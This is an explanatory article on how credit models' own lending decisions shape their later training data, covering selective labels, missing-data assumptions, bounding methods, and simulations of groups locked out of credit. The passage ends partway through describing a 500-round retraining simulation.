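# Feedback loops in AI lending: how loan decisions shape the data that later models learn from

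## How a lender's decisions become its training data

A credit model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default (fail to repay as agreed). Banks, credit card companies and online lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. Older work calls the models scorecards, because many add up points for things like a steady job or a clean payment record. Some lenders now build them with machine learning, in which a program searches the records of past loans for patterns that link applicants' details to repayment.

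A lender's training data comes from its own decisions. The lender can find out whether someone would repay only by lending to them, so refusing an applicant avoids a possible loss but leaves the outcome unknown. The lender then builds its next model from the loans it did make. Its decisions can also affect whether people repay, since a loan is harder to repay at a high interest rate than at a low one. In both cases, the lender's past decisions shape the data behind its future ones, which researchers call a feedback loop.

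### The lending cycle

The cycle begins when someone applies for a loan. The lender gathers the applicant's features, the facts that the model takes as inputs, such as income, existing debts, the age of the oldest account on the credit file, and any missed payments in recent years. From these the model computes a predicted default risk between 0 and 1, which the lender compares with a preset cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15, an applicant at 0.08 gets the loan and an applicant at 0.22 is refused. People in the field call the two groups accepts and rejects. Together they make up the applicant population, and the model has to assess all of it.

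After approving a loan, the lender has to wait months or years for repayment, and a borrower who has paid on time for half a year can still fail later. Lenders therefore set a rule, for example that a loan counts as a default if the borrower falls three months behind within the first year. When that period ends, the lender labels the loan as repaid or defaulted, and this label is what the next model learns to predict. Under a one-year rule, a loan from January 2025 has no label until January 2026, so a lender that builds a new model in early 2026 trains it mostly on loans approved in 2024 or before, using a model that may be two versions old.

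The cycle repeats when the lender retrains. It fits a new model to the labelled loans and uses it in place of the old one to approve and refuse applicants. The lender may still hold the applications of people it turned down, but these have no labels. Some of those people borrowed elsewhere and repaid, and the lender usually never finds out. The first model also learns from the lender's own decisions, because loan officers approve and refuse applicants before there is any model, and their approvals supply the first training set.

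In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) urge keeping the prediction, the decision and the outcome separate for prediction systems in courts, hospitals, welfare offices and finance. In lending, the prediction is a number that affects people only through the decision to approve, refuse or set a price. The outcome comes after that decision, and the lender stores a joint record of both. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a model works as an intervention in people's lives, so good accuracy on past data does not settle whether using it will do any good.

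### How widely lenders use machine learning

Estimates of how many lenders use AI vary considerably with who does the counting and what they count. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives the broadest recent figure. For this worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge questioned 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. About 54% used AI for credit risk and underwriting, the assessment of whom to lend to and on what terms. This includes about 26% that had fully deployed such a system and 28% that were still piloting or developing one.

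The survey was voluntary and self-reported. Firms enthusiastic about AI were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the overall share using it for credit risk. Among firms that had made AI central to their business or were scaling it up, 78% used it for credit risk, compared with 51% of the others. The sample also includes insurers, payment companies and dealers in digital assets, some of which make no loans, and this lowers the overall share.

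Supervisors' data suggest a lower number for large European banks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's biggest banks, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 67% of all the significant banks that reported such a system in production, which implies a total of around 15. The ECB's data collection for 2024 covered 110 banks (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, *AI's impact on banking*, 2025), so roughly one large bank in seven had such a system in production. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. That figure covers AI of any kind, from chatbots to fraud detection, and the EBA gave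 no separate number for credit scoring.

The models are fairly conventional. Singh and colleagues, who work at the ECB and at the Dutch and German central banks, found that the 13 banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. None of the banks used generative AI to score credit. They tended to run the new models beside their older tools, at least at first. In most cases a member of staff made the final decision, but decisions on small retail loans were sometimes automatic.

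None of the 13 banks in the ECB material lets a model go on learning by itself after deployment. This slows the feedback loop but doesn't break it, because the bank's staff will eventually build a replacement model from the loans the bank approved. Human decisions don't break the loop either, because a loan officer's refusal leaves the same gap in the records as an automatic one. In the same material, Singh and colleagues point out that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression, a standard formula that weights each feature and turns the sum into a probability, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Many traditional scorecards use this formula, so surveys of AI adoption may miss lenders whose models are older and simpler but whose data come from the same loop.

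### An example lender

The arithmetic of the loop is easier to follow with a small invented lender. Each month 1,000 people ask it for $100. It gains $15 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses $85 on every default. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, the lender's expected profit on the loan is

15*p* − 85(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 85 dollars,

which is zero when *p* is 0.85. The lender breaks even at 85% repayment, so its cutoff is a predicted default risk of 15%. One default wipes out the gain on nearly six repaid loans, and each percentage point of repayment is worth a dollar per loan.

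Of the 1,000 applicants, 800 have long credit files, meaning a long record of past borrowing, and 200 have short ones. Both groups would repay at a rate of 90%, but the lender does not know this. It has only its model's estimates, which are based on the loans it happened to make before.

If the lender did know, it would approve everyone. Each month 900 borrowers would repay and 100 would default, for a profit of $13,500 − $8,500 = $5,000. The long-file applicants would account for $4,000 of that and the short-file applicants for $1,000.

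### Judging a credit model

Work on credit models often uses three measures. The AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the example lender scored people only on the length of their credit file, its AUC across all applicants would be 0.5, because one in five of its defaulters and one in five of its repayers have short files.

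AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. If a model doubled everyone's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a fixed cutoff would reject many good customers. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match actual default rates. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the applicants it gives a 10% risk will default. A lender that decides by comparing predicted risk with a break-even point needs calibration at least as much as good ranking.

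The bad rate among accepts is the share of approved loans that default. It is the easiest of the three to compute and the most closely tied to the lender's accounts, but it depends on the approval cutoff as well as the model. A lender can lower it by approving fewer people, but doing so also reduces its business.

Suppose the example lender's model correctly puts long-file applicants at 10% risk but puts short-file applicants at 20%, double their true risk. The lender refuses all 200 people with short files. It makes 800 loans and 80 of them default, a bad rate of 10%, the same as if it had lent to everyone. The predicted risk on those 800 loans was also 10%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on the lender's own books. The mistake costs the lender $1,000 a month in profit and denies loans to 180 people who would have repaid them, but neither effect appears in the figures the lender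 can compute.

### Selecting outcomes and changing them

The short-file applicants are an example of selection. The lender's decision determined which outcomes it would see, but refusing the 200 people did not change their ability to repay. Researchers call the resulting data problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through.

A lending decision can also change the outcome. Suppose the same lender accepts the 200 short-file applicants but charges them a higher price, and the heavier payments raise defaults among them from 20 a month to 32. The lender now has an accurate label for every applicant, and its records show a 16% default rate for people with short files. But that rate describes people paying the higher price. If the lender treats it as a fixed trait of short-file borrowers, it will conclude that they were always risky and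 that it was right to charge them more.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on predictions that affect what they predict, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) name each of these effects, using terms from an earlier classification by Pagan and colleagues. An "ML model feedback loop" occurs when later training data contain only the loans that a lender approved. An "outcome feedback loop" occurs when a higher interest rate raises the chance of default and the default then enters the training data. They also list loops in which a decision alters a person's features, as when a repaid loan lengthens a credit file, and loops in which people adjust their behaviour because they know a model is being used to assess them. In these further loops, as in the outcome feedback loop, the lender's actions change the person or the outcome.

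Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-fulfilling loops, such as when a high interest rate helps cause the predicted default, from self-negating ones, in which the response to a prediction prevents the predicted event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the forecast turns out wrong, as the school intended. The paper surveys the theory of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes or the population they are about once someone acts on them. Its first running example is a bank deciding on loans.

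Suppose a lender could look up whether each person it refused would have repaid a loan on its usual terms. This would solve the selection problem, because the lender would have the missing outcomes. But its decisions would still affect whether borrowers repay. The same borrower might repay at one price and default at another, so the lender would need to predict the outcome under each decision it might make. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for interest rates, making the predicted risk conditional on the rate. They think it is harder to deal with customers who rearrange their finances to suit the model, because this undoes the correlations the model was built on.

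In practice the two mechanisms operate at the same time. A lender that refuses some applicants and charges others more has no repayment data on the first group and changes how the second group repays. It cannot easily tell from its own loan book how much of a bad result comes from each mechanism. Selection is simpler to reason about because it leaves applicants unchanged and only limits what the lender knows about them. It is therefore sensible to study selection alone first, over several rounds of retraining, then borrowers' responses, and finally both together.

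## What approved loans can and cannot reveal

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it made. How much those loans can reveal about all its applicants depends on why the other outcomes are missing and whether the lender ever lent to people like those it refused.

### Selective labels

For each applicant, let *X* stand for the recorded features, *A* for acceptance (1 if the applicant received a loan, 0 if not) and *Y* for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). *Y* is what would happen if the applicant borrowed on the lender's usual terms, so rejected applicants have a *Y* too. The lender records *X* and *A* for every applicant but sees *Y* only when *A* = 1.

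*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. Its example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Economists had worked on selectively observed data since the 1970s. The newer concern was how to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers when those people's choices had determined which outcomes were observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) similarly describes the core difficulty as test data that come from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

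A model fitted to approved loans estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 1), the chance of default among people with given features who got a loan. The lender needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance among everyone with those features who applies. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, draw this distinction, and a standard identity connects the two quantities:

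Among applicants with characteristics *X*, the probability of the outcome *Y* = 1 is the average of its probabilities for approved applicants (*A* = 1) and rejected applicants (*A* = 0), weighted by the probabilities of approval and rejection: P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*A* = 1 | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 1) + P(*A* = 0 | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 0).

The lender can estimate every term except the last, the default rate among rejected applicants with those features. Any method for handling selective labels has to find out that rate, assume a value for it, or put limits on it.

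### Why an outcome is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Loan outcomes are *missing completely at random* if approval has nothing to do with the applicant. For example, if a lender chose borrowers by lottery, they would be a random sample of its applicants.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if acceptance depends only on recorded features. Despite the name, the decision need not involve chance. Suppose a lender approved people with a predicted risk of up to 15% in the spring and up to 10% in the autumn. Someone at 12% would have been approved in the spring but rejected in the autumn. Unless the applicants changed between the seasons, the spring loans show how similar applicants rejected in the autumn would have repaid. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 0) equals P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 1), so the unknown first term can be estimated from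 approved loans.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* if acceptance also depends on something unrecorded that is linked to repayment. For example, a loan officer might interview 100 applicants whose recorded features are identical and lend to the 60 who make a good impression. Of those 60, 57 repay, while only 30 of the other 40 would have repaid. A model trained on the 60 loans estimates a 5% default risk for anyone with these features, but the true figure for the whole group is 13%. If the lender then drops the interviews and uses the model to lend to all 100, the model's forecast implies a profit of $1,000 at the example lender's prices ($15 gained on a repaid loan, $85 lost on a default). The lender makes $200, compared with $600 when the officer was choosing.

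Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a bank sees an outcome only if it makes an offer and the applicant accepts, and that the applicant may have a competing offer the bank doesn't know about. If applicants with better offers decline, those who accept may be worse risks than their files suggest.

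Whether outcomes are missing at random also depends on which features the next model uses. If an old model used job history and the new one leaves it out, job history becomes an unrecorded influence on acceptance in the new model's data, even though the lender has it on file.

### Evidence from a change in loan officers' pay

Something close to the interview example happened at a large American bank. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a pilot in the bank's New England small-business lending unit, where officers interviewed applicants and could act on soft information, meaning impressions that no credit file contains. In January 2005 the bank moved about half the officers from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus based on how much they lent, how many loans they made and how fast they decided. The bank had inherited two personnel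 computer systems from a merger, and it put the officers on one of them into the pilot. The assignment was not random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers.

The bank wanted new customers, but the number and quality of applications did not rise. Instead, the officers on the bonus approved a larger share of applications. The number of new loans rose by 31% and the average loan by 15%. The approved borrowers looked as creditworthy on paper as before, yet they defaulted more often. The bonus raised the share of loans that fell 90 days behind within a year by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 4.3%. In approval decisions, the weight on outside credit scores nearly doubled, while the weight on the officers' own risk ratings fell by two-thirds, to a level that Agarwal and Ben-David could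 not distinguish from zero.

They then fitted a default model to the recorded features of the bank's 2004 loans and applied it to the 2005 loans. The model predicted defaults on loans from officers who had stayed on salary. For officers on the bonus, its predictions had no detectable relation to who defaulted. The 2004 loans had all passed a screen that used soft information, so the model estimated the risk of borrowers who could pass it. Its estimates no longer held once the officers on the bonus stopped screening in the same way.

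Soft information probably explains only part of the model's failure. The 2004 model failed mainly on unusually large loans and still worked on loans of ordinary size. Officers on the bonus lent more than the applicant had asked for in 17% of their loans, compared with 3% for salaried officers. Larger loans are harder to repay, so loan size may have caused some of the extra defaults. Loans unlikely to be approved under the 2004 standards give better evidence for soft information. They were somewhat riskier under either pay scheme, but the link between low approval odds and risk was more than twice as strong under the bonus. Salaried officers who approved a weak file often had a good reason, and officers on the bonus seem to have had one less often.

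### Applicants with no chance of approval

If a computer makes every decision by comparing a score with a cutoff, so that nothing relevant goes unrecorded, outcomes are missing at random. The standard correction is to weight each approved loan by 1/P(*A* = 1 | *X*), the inverse of the probability of approval. For example, if a lender approved a quarter of the applicants of some type, it can count each of those loans four times, which gives that type its proper share of the training data.

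This works only if every applicant had some chance of approval, a condition that statisticians call positivity or overlap. Under a fixed cutoff, applicants above the line had no chance. The example lender approved none of its 200 short-file applicants, so it has no short-file loans to weight. It can still predict outcomes for these applicants by extending a pattern found among people with long files, but it has no data to check whether the pattern holds for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even when everything relevant is recorded, because the cases that decision-makers find easiest to refuse never get a label.

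De-Arteaga and colleagues propose relying on the experts where the experts agree. If the records suggest that people almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the analyst adds those cases to the training data with the outcome that the refusals imply. They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline, where experienced staff may well be right about the obvious cases. The rule is risky for lending because it would enter all 200 of the example lender's short-file applicants as defaulters, when 180 of them would have repaid. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the problem of experts sharing a mistake to later work.

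Approved loans can leave out a large share of applicants. The American online lender LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 in 2012. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 applications from that year and found that 180,903 of them, or 46%, had recorded scores below the minimum. None of these applicants received a loan.

A lender's data can't easily satisfy both the missing-at-random and overlap conditions. A fully automatic rule satisfies the first because it uses only recorded features, but it treats applicants with the same features identically, so nobody above the risk cutoff gets a loan and there is no overlap. Loan officers with discretion create overlap by approving one applicant and refusing another with an identical file, but they often do so for reasons they didn't record, which violates missing at random. A lender can satisfy both conditions by deliberately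 lending to some people it would normally refuse. Changing the cutoff over time also works, but only for applicants between the old and new cutoffs.

### How much the records leave open

A lender can calculate limits on the repayment rate across all its applicants without assuming anything about those it refused. The example lender approved 800 long-file applicants, of whom 90%, or 720, repaid. Of the 200 it refused, anywhere from none to all might have repaid. If it had approved all 1,000, between 720 and 920 would have repaid, a rate of 72% to 92%. The true rate is 90%, but the lender's records contain no evidence for 90% over 75%.

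Economists call these worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski developed them in work beginning in 1989. The lower end is the share of applicants accepted times their repayment rate, and the upper end adds the share refused. The range is therefore as wide as the refusal rate. Another ten years of loans made under the same rule would give a more precise repayment rate for applicants with long credit files but would not narrow the 20-point gap.

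The range for profit is wider still. Lending to everyone could bring the lender anything from a $13,000 monthly loss to a $7,000 monthly profit, compared with the $4,000 it makes now. The true figure is a $5,000 profit, but a cautious manager who knew only this range would have no reason to change the lending rule.

Missing outcomes can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. Mansouri gives a simple example in which all applicants have the same features, the lender knows the outcomes of a quarter of them, and half of those defaulted. One model predicts that everyone will repay, and another predicts that everyone will default. Both are wrong on half of the known cases. If all the applicants with unknown outcomes would repay, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the second about 87.5%. If they would all default, the error rates are reversed.

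### Narrowing the range

Comparing lenient decision-makers with strict ones can narrow the range. Suppose the example lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each officer. A strict officer approves only the 800 people with long files, so the repayment rate of all applicants is between 72% and 92%, as before. A more lenient officer also approves 100 of the 200 people with short files, and 810 of her 900 borrowers repay, which puts the rate between 81% and 91%. Because assignment was random, both officers saw the same kind of applicants, so her narrower range also holds for his. With many officers, the lower bound comes from the officer with the most borrowers who repaid, and the upper bound from the officer with the most who defaulted.

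Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, in a method they call contraction. Say the lenient officer's 900 loans included 90 defaults and the strict officer's 800 included 80. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, removes the 100 whom the model rates riskiest, and counts the defaults among the remaining 800. If 65 of them defaulted, the model beats the strict officer at the same approval rate. The comparison uses only outcomes the lender saw, so it is valid even if both officers relied on unrecorded information. The analyst can't test the model on the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused, and assumes that the model would refuse them too.

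Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use data from several decision-makers to train a classifier as well as to test one. Both uses depend on cases being assigned to decision-makers at random, or nearly so. Some courts assign judges this way, but bank customers tend to go to their local branch, and branches serve different groups of people. A lender that automates its decisions has no lenient and strict officers to compare, though it could compare decisions made before and after a change in its approval cutoff.

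Lenders can also learn from a related outcome that they see for every applicant, such as whether the applicant defaulted on another bank's credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use this outcome to bound how often rejected applicants would have defaulted. This requires assuming that the card record matches the loan outcome equally often for rejected and accepted applicants with the same features.

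The analyst can also limit how different rejects can be from accepts. Γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the largest allowed ratio of the default rate of rejects to that of accepts with the same recorded features. If Γ = 1 and the ratio can't fall below 1 either, the two rates are equal and outcomes are missing at random. With no limit on the ratio, the bounds are the worst-case ones. The example lender has no short-file accepts, so it would have to limit the ratio between short-file and long-file default rates, which is a bolder assumption. Suppose it assumes that short-file applicants default at least as often as long-file ones, but no more than twice as often. Their default rate then lies between 10% and 20%, and the repayment rate of all applicants between 88% and 90%. The lender breaks even at a 15% default rate, so lending to short-file applicants is profitable if they default less than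 1.5 times as often as long-file ones. Its loan records can't show whether they do, but people who know the business can debate whether the ratio is likely to be below 1.5.

### Two studies of an Australian bank

Researchers have tried these ideas in two studies of personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. Both used default within five months as the definition of default, and 2.0% of funded loans met it.

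Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, looked for a model that gave applicants from disadvantaged areas risk scores closer to everyone else's without losing accuracy. They used 7,414 applications from people who were new to the bank, which funded 44.9% of them. Because no one knew how the unfunded applicants would have repaid, they simulated a funding decision and a loan outcome for each applicant, using a fifth of the sample to estimate how funding and default depended on recorded features. They trained the models using outcomes from only the loans funded in the simulation, then tested them on everyone.

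Some models used only the funded loans, one reweighted those loans, and others also used estimated outcomes for the unfunded applicants. Scoring the models on funded applicants alone understated the gap between areas for every method. It also overstated the AUC of the models trained only on funded loans and of the reweighted model. This was a mild test because the simulated outcomes depended only on recorded features and chance, so they were missing at random by design. The misleading scores came entirely from the different mix of people among the funded.

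Rambachan and colleagues dropped the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. They had data on 372,346 applications, about a third of which the bank had funded. Because the outcomes of the rest were unknown, the worst-case bounds put the default rate of all applicants between roughly 0.7% and 67%, a range too wide to be useful. The researchers instead assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and at most Γ times as likely. They then examined how their assessment of an ordinary credit model trained on funded loans changed as Γ rose.

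| Measure | If missing at random | With a limit on rejects' risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (Γ = 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (Γ = 1.5) |

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A value of 0.143 is oddly high for loans that default 2% of the time, since predicting 2% for everybody would score about 0.02. The width of the range is therefore more informative than its level. For AUC, even if rejected applicants are at most one and a half times as risky, the model could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to reasonably good.

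They also built a cautious credit model, which gives each applicant the highest risk that the limit allows. With Γ = 2, that risk is the ordinary estimate multiplied by one plus the chance of not getting a loan. An applicant with an ordinary estimate of 4% gets a cautious estimate of 4.4% if the bank funded 90% of similar applicants, and 7.6% if it funded 10%. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to the cautious model would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

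The same approach can test a particular finding. On funded loans, the ordinary model's error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculate that this difference could vanish across all applicants only if the analysis allows unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones. Anyone who dismisses the difference has to argue that a ratio that high is plausible. The method still needs overlap, meaning that some applicants comparable to the unfunded ones must have received loans.

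### Identification results from 2026

Two papers from late 2026 examine which conclusions still hold when the missing outcomes remain unknown. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between a model's accuracy for two groups and its fairness between them. If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, the data determine the whole trade-off. They also consider the case where acceptance could have depended on anything. For that case, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are, and give a test for whether the current model could be on the best available trade-off. If it couldn't be, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

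Data on approved loans can sometimes show that a new model makes bad decisions, even though nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose the lender once funded 90% of the applicants with certain features, and 95% of those repaid. Then at least 85.5% of the whole group would repay, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. A new model that refuses this group is therefore wrong about most of its members. This matters for discrimination law, where a court may ask whether a fairer and equally accurate alternative existed. Liu, Molinari and Velez have not yet applied their method to real data, and it can't help with groups of applicants whom nobody ever funded.

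Mansouri measures tail loss, a model's average loss over its worst 5% of cases. On the LendingClub data, he compared plain logistic regression, a version that counted each default twice, and boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The version with double-counted defaults had the lowest tail loss on issued loans, 0.661. But even with the hidden outcomes treated as missing at random, it had the highest estimated tail loss for all applicants, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for plain logistic regression and 0.733 for boosting. These estimates rely on extrapolation for the 46% of applicants below the score minimum, so they show that the ranking is fragile but do not settle which model is best.

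He checked the method on issued loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes themselves. An analyst who wrongly assumed the hidden outcomes were missing at random would have picked a better model in all 120 model comparisons and been wrong in 16. With the correct limit on the hidden outcomes, the method ranked 37 of the 60 pairs correctly at the 5% tail and left the other 23 undecided.

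Mansouri also worked out that the hidden outcomes most worth recovering are those that could plausibly go either way and would greatly affect the model's measured loss. In the same experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, prioritized this way, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about tail loss, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. The experiment could recover these outcomes because the loans existed and the researcher had only masked the results, whereas a rejected applicant has no loan to look up.

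## What happens when a model is retrained only on the loans it approved

Retraining a model only on the loans it approved tends to correct a lender that approves too many people, but not one that refuses too many. If the lender approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the next training set and raises the predicted risk of similar applicants. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, no outcome is recorded, so the next training set gains no evidence for approving similar applicants.

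### A lock-out after 20 loans

Suppose the example lender, which breaks even at 85% repayment, tests its short-file applicants by lending to 20 of them. From then on, it approves the whole group as long as at least 85% of its short-file borrowers so far have repaid. These applicants would repay at 90%, so the expected number of defaults is two. The lender still approves the group after three defaults, which leave observed repayment at exactly 85%. But there is about a 13% chance of four or more defaults, which would bring observed repayment to 80% or lower and lead the lender to refuse the group.

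After that, the lender makes no short-file loans, so every later model learns from the same 20 loans and produces the same estimate. As in the earlier example, refusing the group costs the lender $1,000 a month ($5 on each of 200 applicants), and its accounts don't show the loss.

Now suppose that only 80% of short-file applicants would repay, so that each loan loses $5 on average. There is about a 41% chance of three or fewer defaults in the first 20 loans, in which case the lender wrongly approves the group and loses $1,000 a month on 200 loans. The outcomes of one month's loans would bring observed repayment below 85% more than nine times in ten. If those outcomes take a year to arrive, the lender might lose about $12,000 before it stops. Mistakenly refusing the group costs the same each month, but the lender never receives the data that would correct the mistake.

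A larger test makes the mistaken refusal less likely. With 100 first loans instead of 20, the chance that a group with a true repayment rate of 90% shows a rate below 85% is about 4%, and with 200 loans it is about 1%.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano prove a more general result in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020). They consider a group that makes up a tenth of all cases and whose features don't overlap with anyone else's, so other people's outcomes give no information about it. The lender starts with a random sample of all applicants and then retrains only on the loans it approves. If the group is better than the cutoff by no more than about one standard error (the typical sampling error of the group's average), the lender may reject it permanently, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The short-file applicants meet this condition after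 20 loans, when their 5-point margin is smaller than the standard error of 6.7 points. After 200 loans, the standard error is 2.1 points and they no longer meet it.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain why only one of the two mistakes lasts. They study a "greedy" learner, which always takes the action that looks best on the data so far. They prove that it has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on the wrong action forever whenever a "decoy" exists. A decoy is a false belief about the payoffs that makes the wrong action look best but is correct about that action's own payoff. In the example, approving a short-file applicant earns $5 and refusing earns nothing, and the decoy is the belief that approving loses $5. A lender with that belief keeps refusing and earns nothing, as it expected, so it never sees evidence that the belief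 is false. If approving does lose $5, no decoy exists, because a lender that keeps approving will learn that it loses money.

### Twelve rounds with a group shut out

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulate this kind of lock-out in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. They call it censoring, meaning that a system refuses everyone with certain features in every round. The group may really be a bad risk, but the lender can't find out. The paper describes four ways censoring can start.

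The first cause is unrepresentative starting data. Under redlining, American lenders refused loans across whole neighbourhoods, many of them mainly Black, so their records contain few or no borrowers from those places who repaid. The second is unreliable records. In one worked example, 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayers as defaulters. The lender requires better than even odds of repayment, so it refuses the group because it sees only 42 repayments. The third is a change in the approval rule, as might happen in a recession, which excludes a group that later models never readmit. The fourth is a change in the features, for example if applicants no longer have to report whether they own a home.

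For each of the four, Chien and colleagues compare the AUC on the lender's own loans with the AUC on all applicants.

| How the group is shut out | AUC the lender sees | True AUC | True AUC without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repayers from the group in the first data | 0.811 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Repayments recorded as defaults | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| One-time change to the approval rule | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
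| Shift in a feature | 0.787 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

The second row covers a single round in which all the approved applicants have identical features, so the model can't rank them and its observed AUC must be 0.5. In the other three rows, the observed AUC is close to 0.8 while the true AUC is below 0.67.

The main experiment uses the first kind of fault. The researchers took a group that made up 15% of applicants and left everyone in it who had repaid out of the first training set. In each of 12 rounds, they fitted a logistic regression to all the labelled loans so far, used it to judge 100 new applicants and some previously rejected applicants who had reapplied, and approved those with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%. They ran the experiment ten times in each of eight simulated populations, which differed in how the features related to repayment.

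One remedy they tried was to approve 1% of rejected applicants at random, either with equal chances or with higher chances for those the model rated riskiest. Another was to tell each rejected applicant which changes to their features would get them approved, which researchers call recourse. The simulation assumed that everyone followed this advice before applying again. The table shows results for the first population, in which group membership actually raised the chance of repayment.

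| System | Share of the group approved | AUC the lender sees | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Fault, no remedy | 0.0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Random approval, equal chances | 14.6% | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| Random approval, favouring the riskiest | 21.3% | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Advice | 41.6% | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| Advice and random approval (equal chances) | 53.0% | 0.767 | 0.738 |

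Retraining alone never readmitted the group. Across the eight populations, the faulty system approved between 0% and 2.7% of the group, compared with 33.5% to 65.5% for the sound one. Where a few loans did get through, they were not enough to correct the model within 12 rounds. The faulty system also had a higher observed AUC, so a lender choosing between the two on its own loan data would have picked the faulty one.

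Advice helped because it let some members of the group raise their other features enough to pass the cutoff despite the model's penalty for belonging to the group. When they repaid, the penalty shrank. Advice fails if applicants can't make the necessary change. In one test, the group regained access to loans when applicants could raise a feature to 1.5, but not when the limit was 1. Advice also does little good if the feature has no effect on repayment. In a population where neither of the features applicants could change affected repayment, following the advice reduced bad outcomes by 3.2%, compared with 21.7% in the first population.

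Favouring the riskiest rejects was less reliable than it appears in the table. Chien and colleagues write that it led to more approvals for the group than equal chances in every setting, but their results show fewer in three of the eight populations. Where group membership had no effect on repayment, favouring the riskiest rejects led to the approval of 1.2% of the group, compared with 12.3% under equal chances.

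These simulations show that a lock-out can survive retraining, but not how often real lenders cause one. The researchers started from an extreme case by deleting every repayer in the group. The twelve rounds may also represent a long time: 24 years, if rounds are two years apart, which Chien and colleagues give as the usual gap in lending.

### Five hundred rounds without an isolated group

A model retrained only on the loans it approved can improve steadily and still fall short of one trained on all applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, simulates a lender that receives 100 applications per round, 70 of which would default. The lender approves the 15 applicants its model ranks safest. In the first round it has no model, so it ranks applicants by a single strong feature, much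 as a new lender might use a credit bureau's score. It then retrains on all its loans after each round, for 500 rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the outcomes of all applicants, including the rejected ones, data no real lender would have. They repeated the simulation 100 times.

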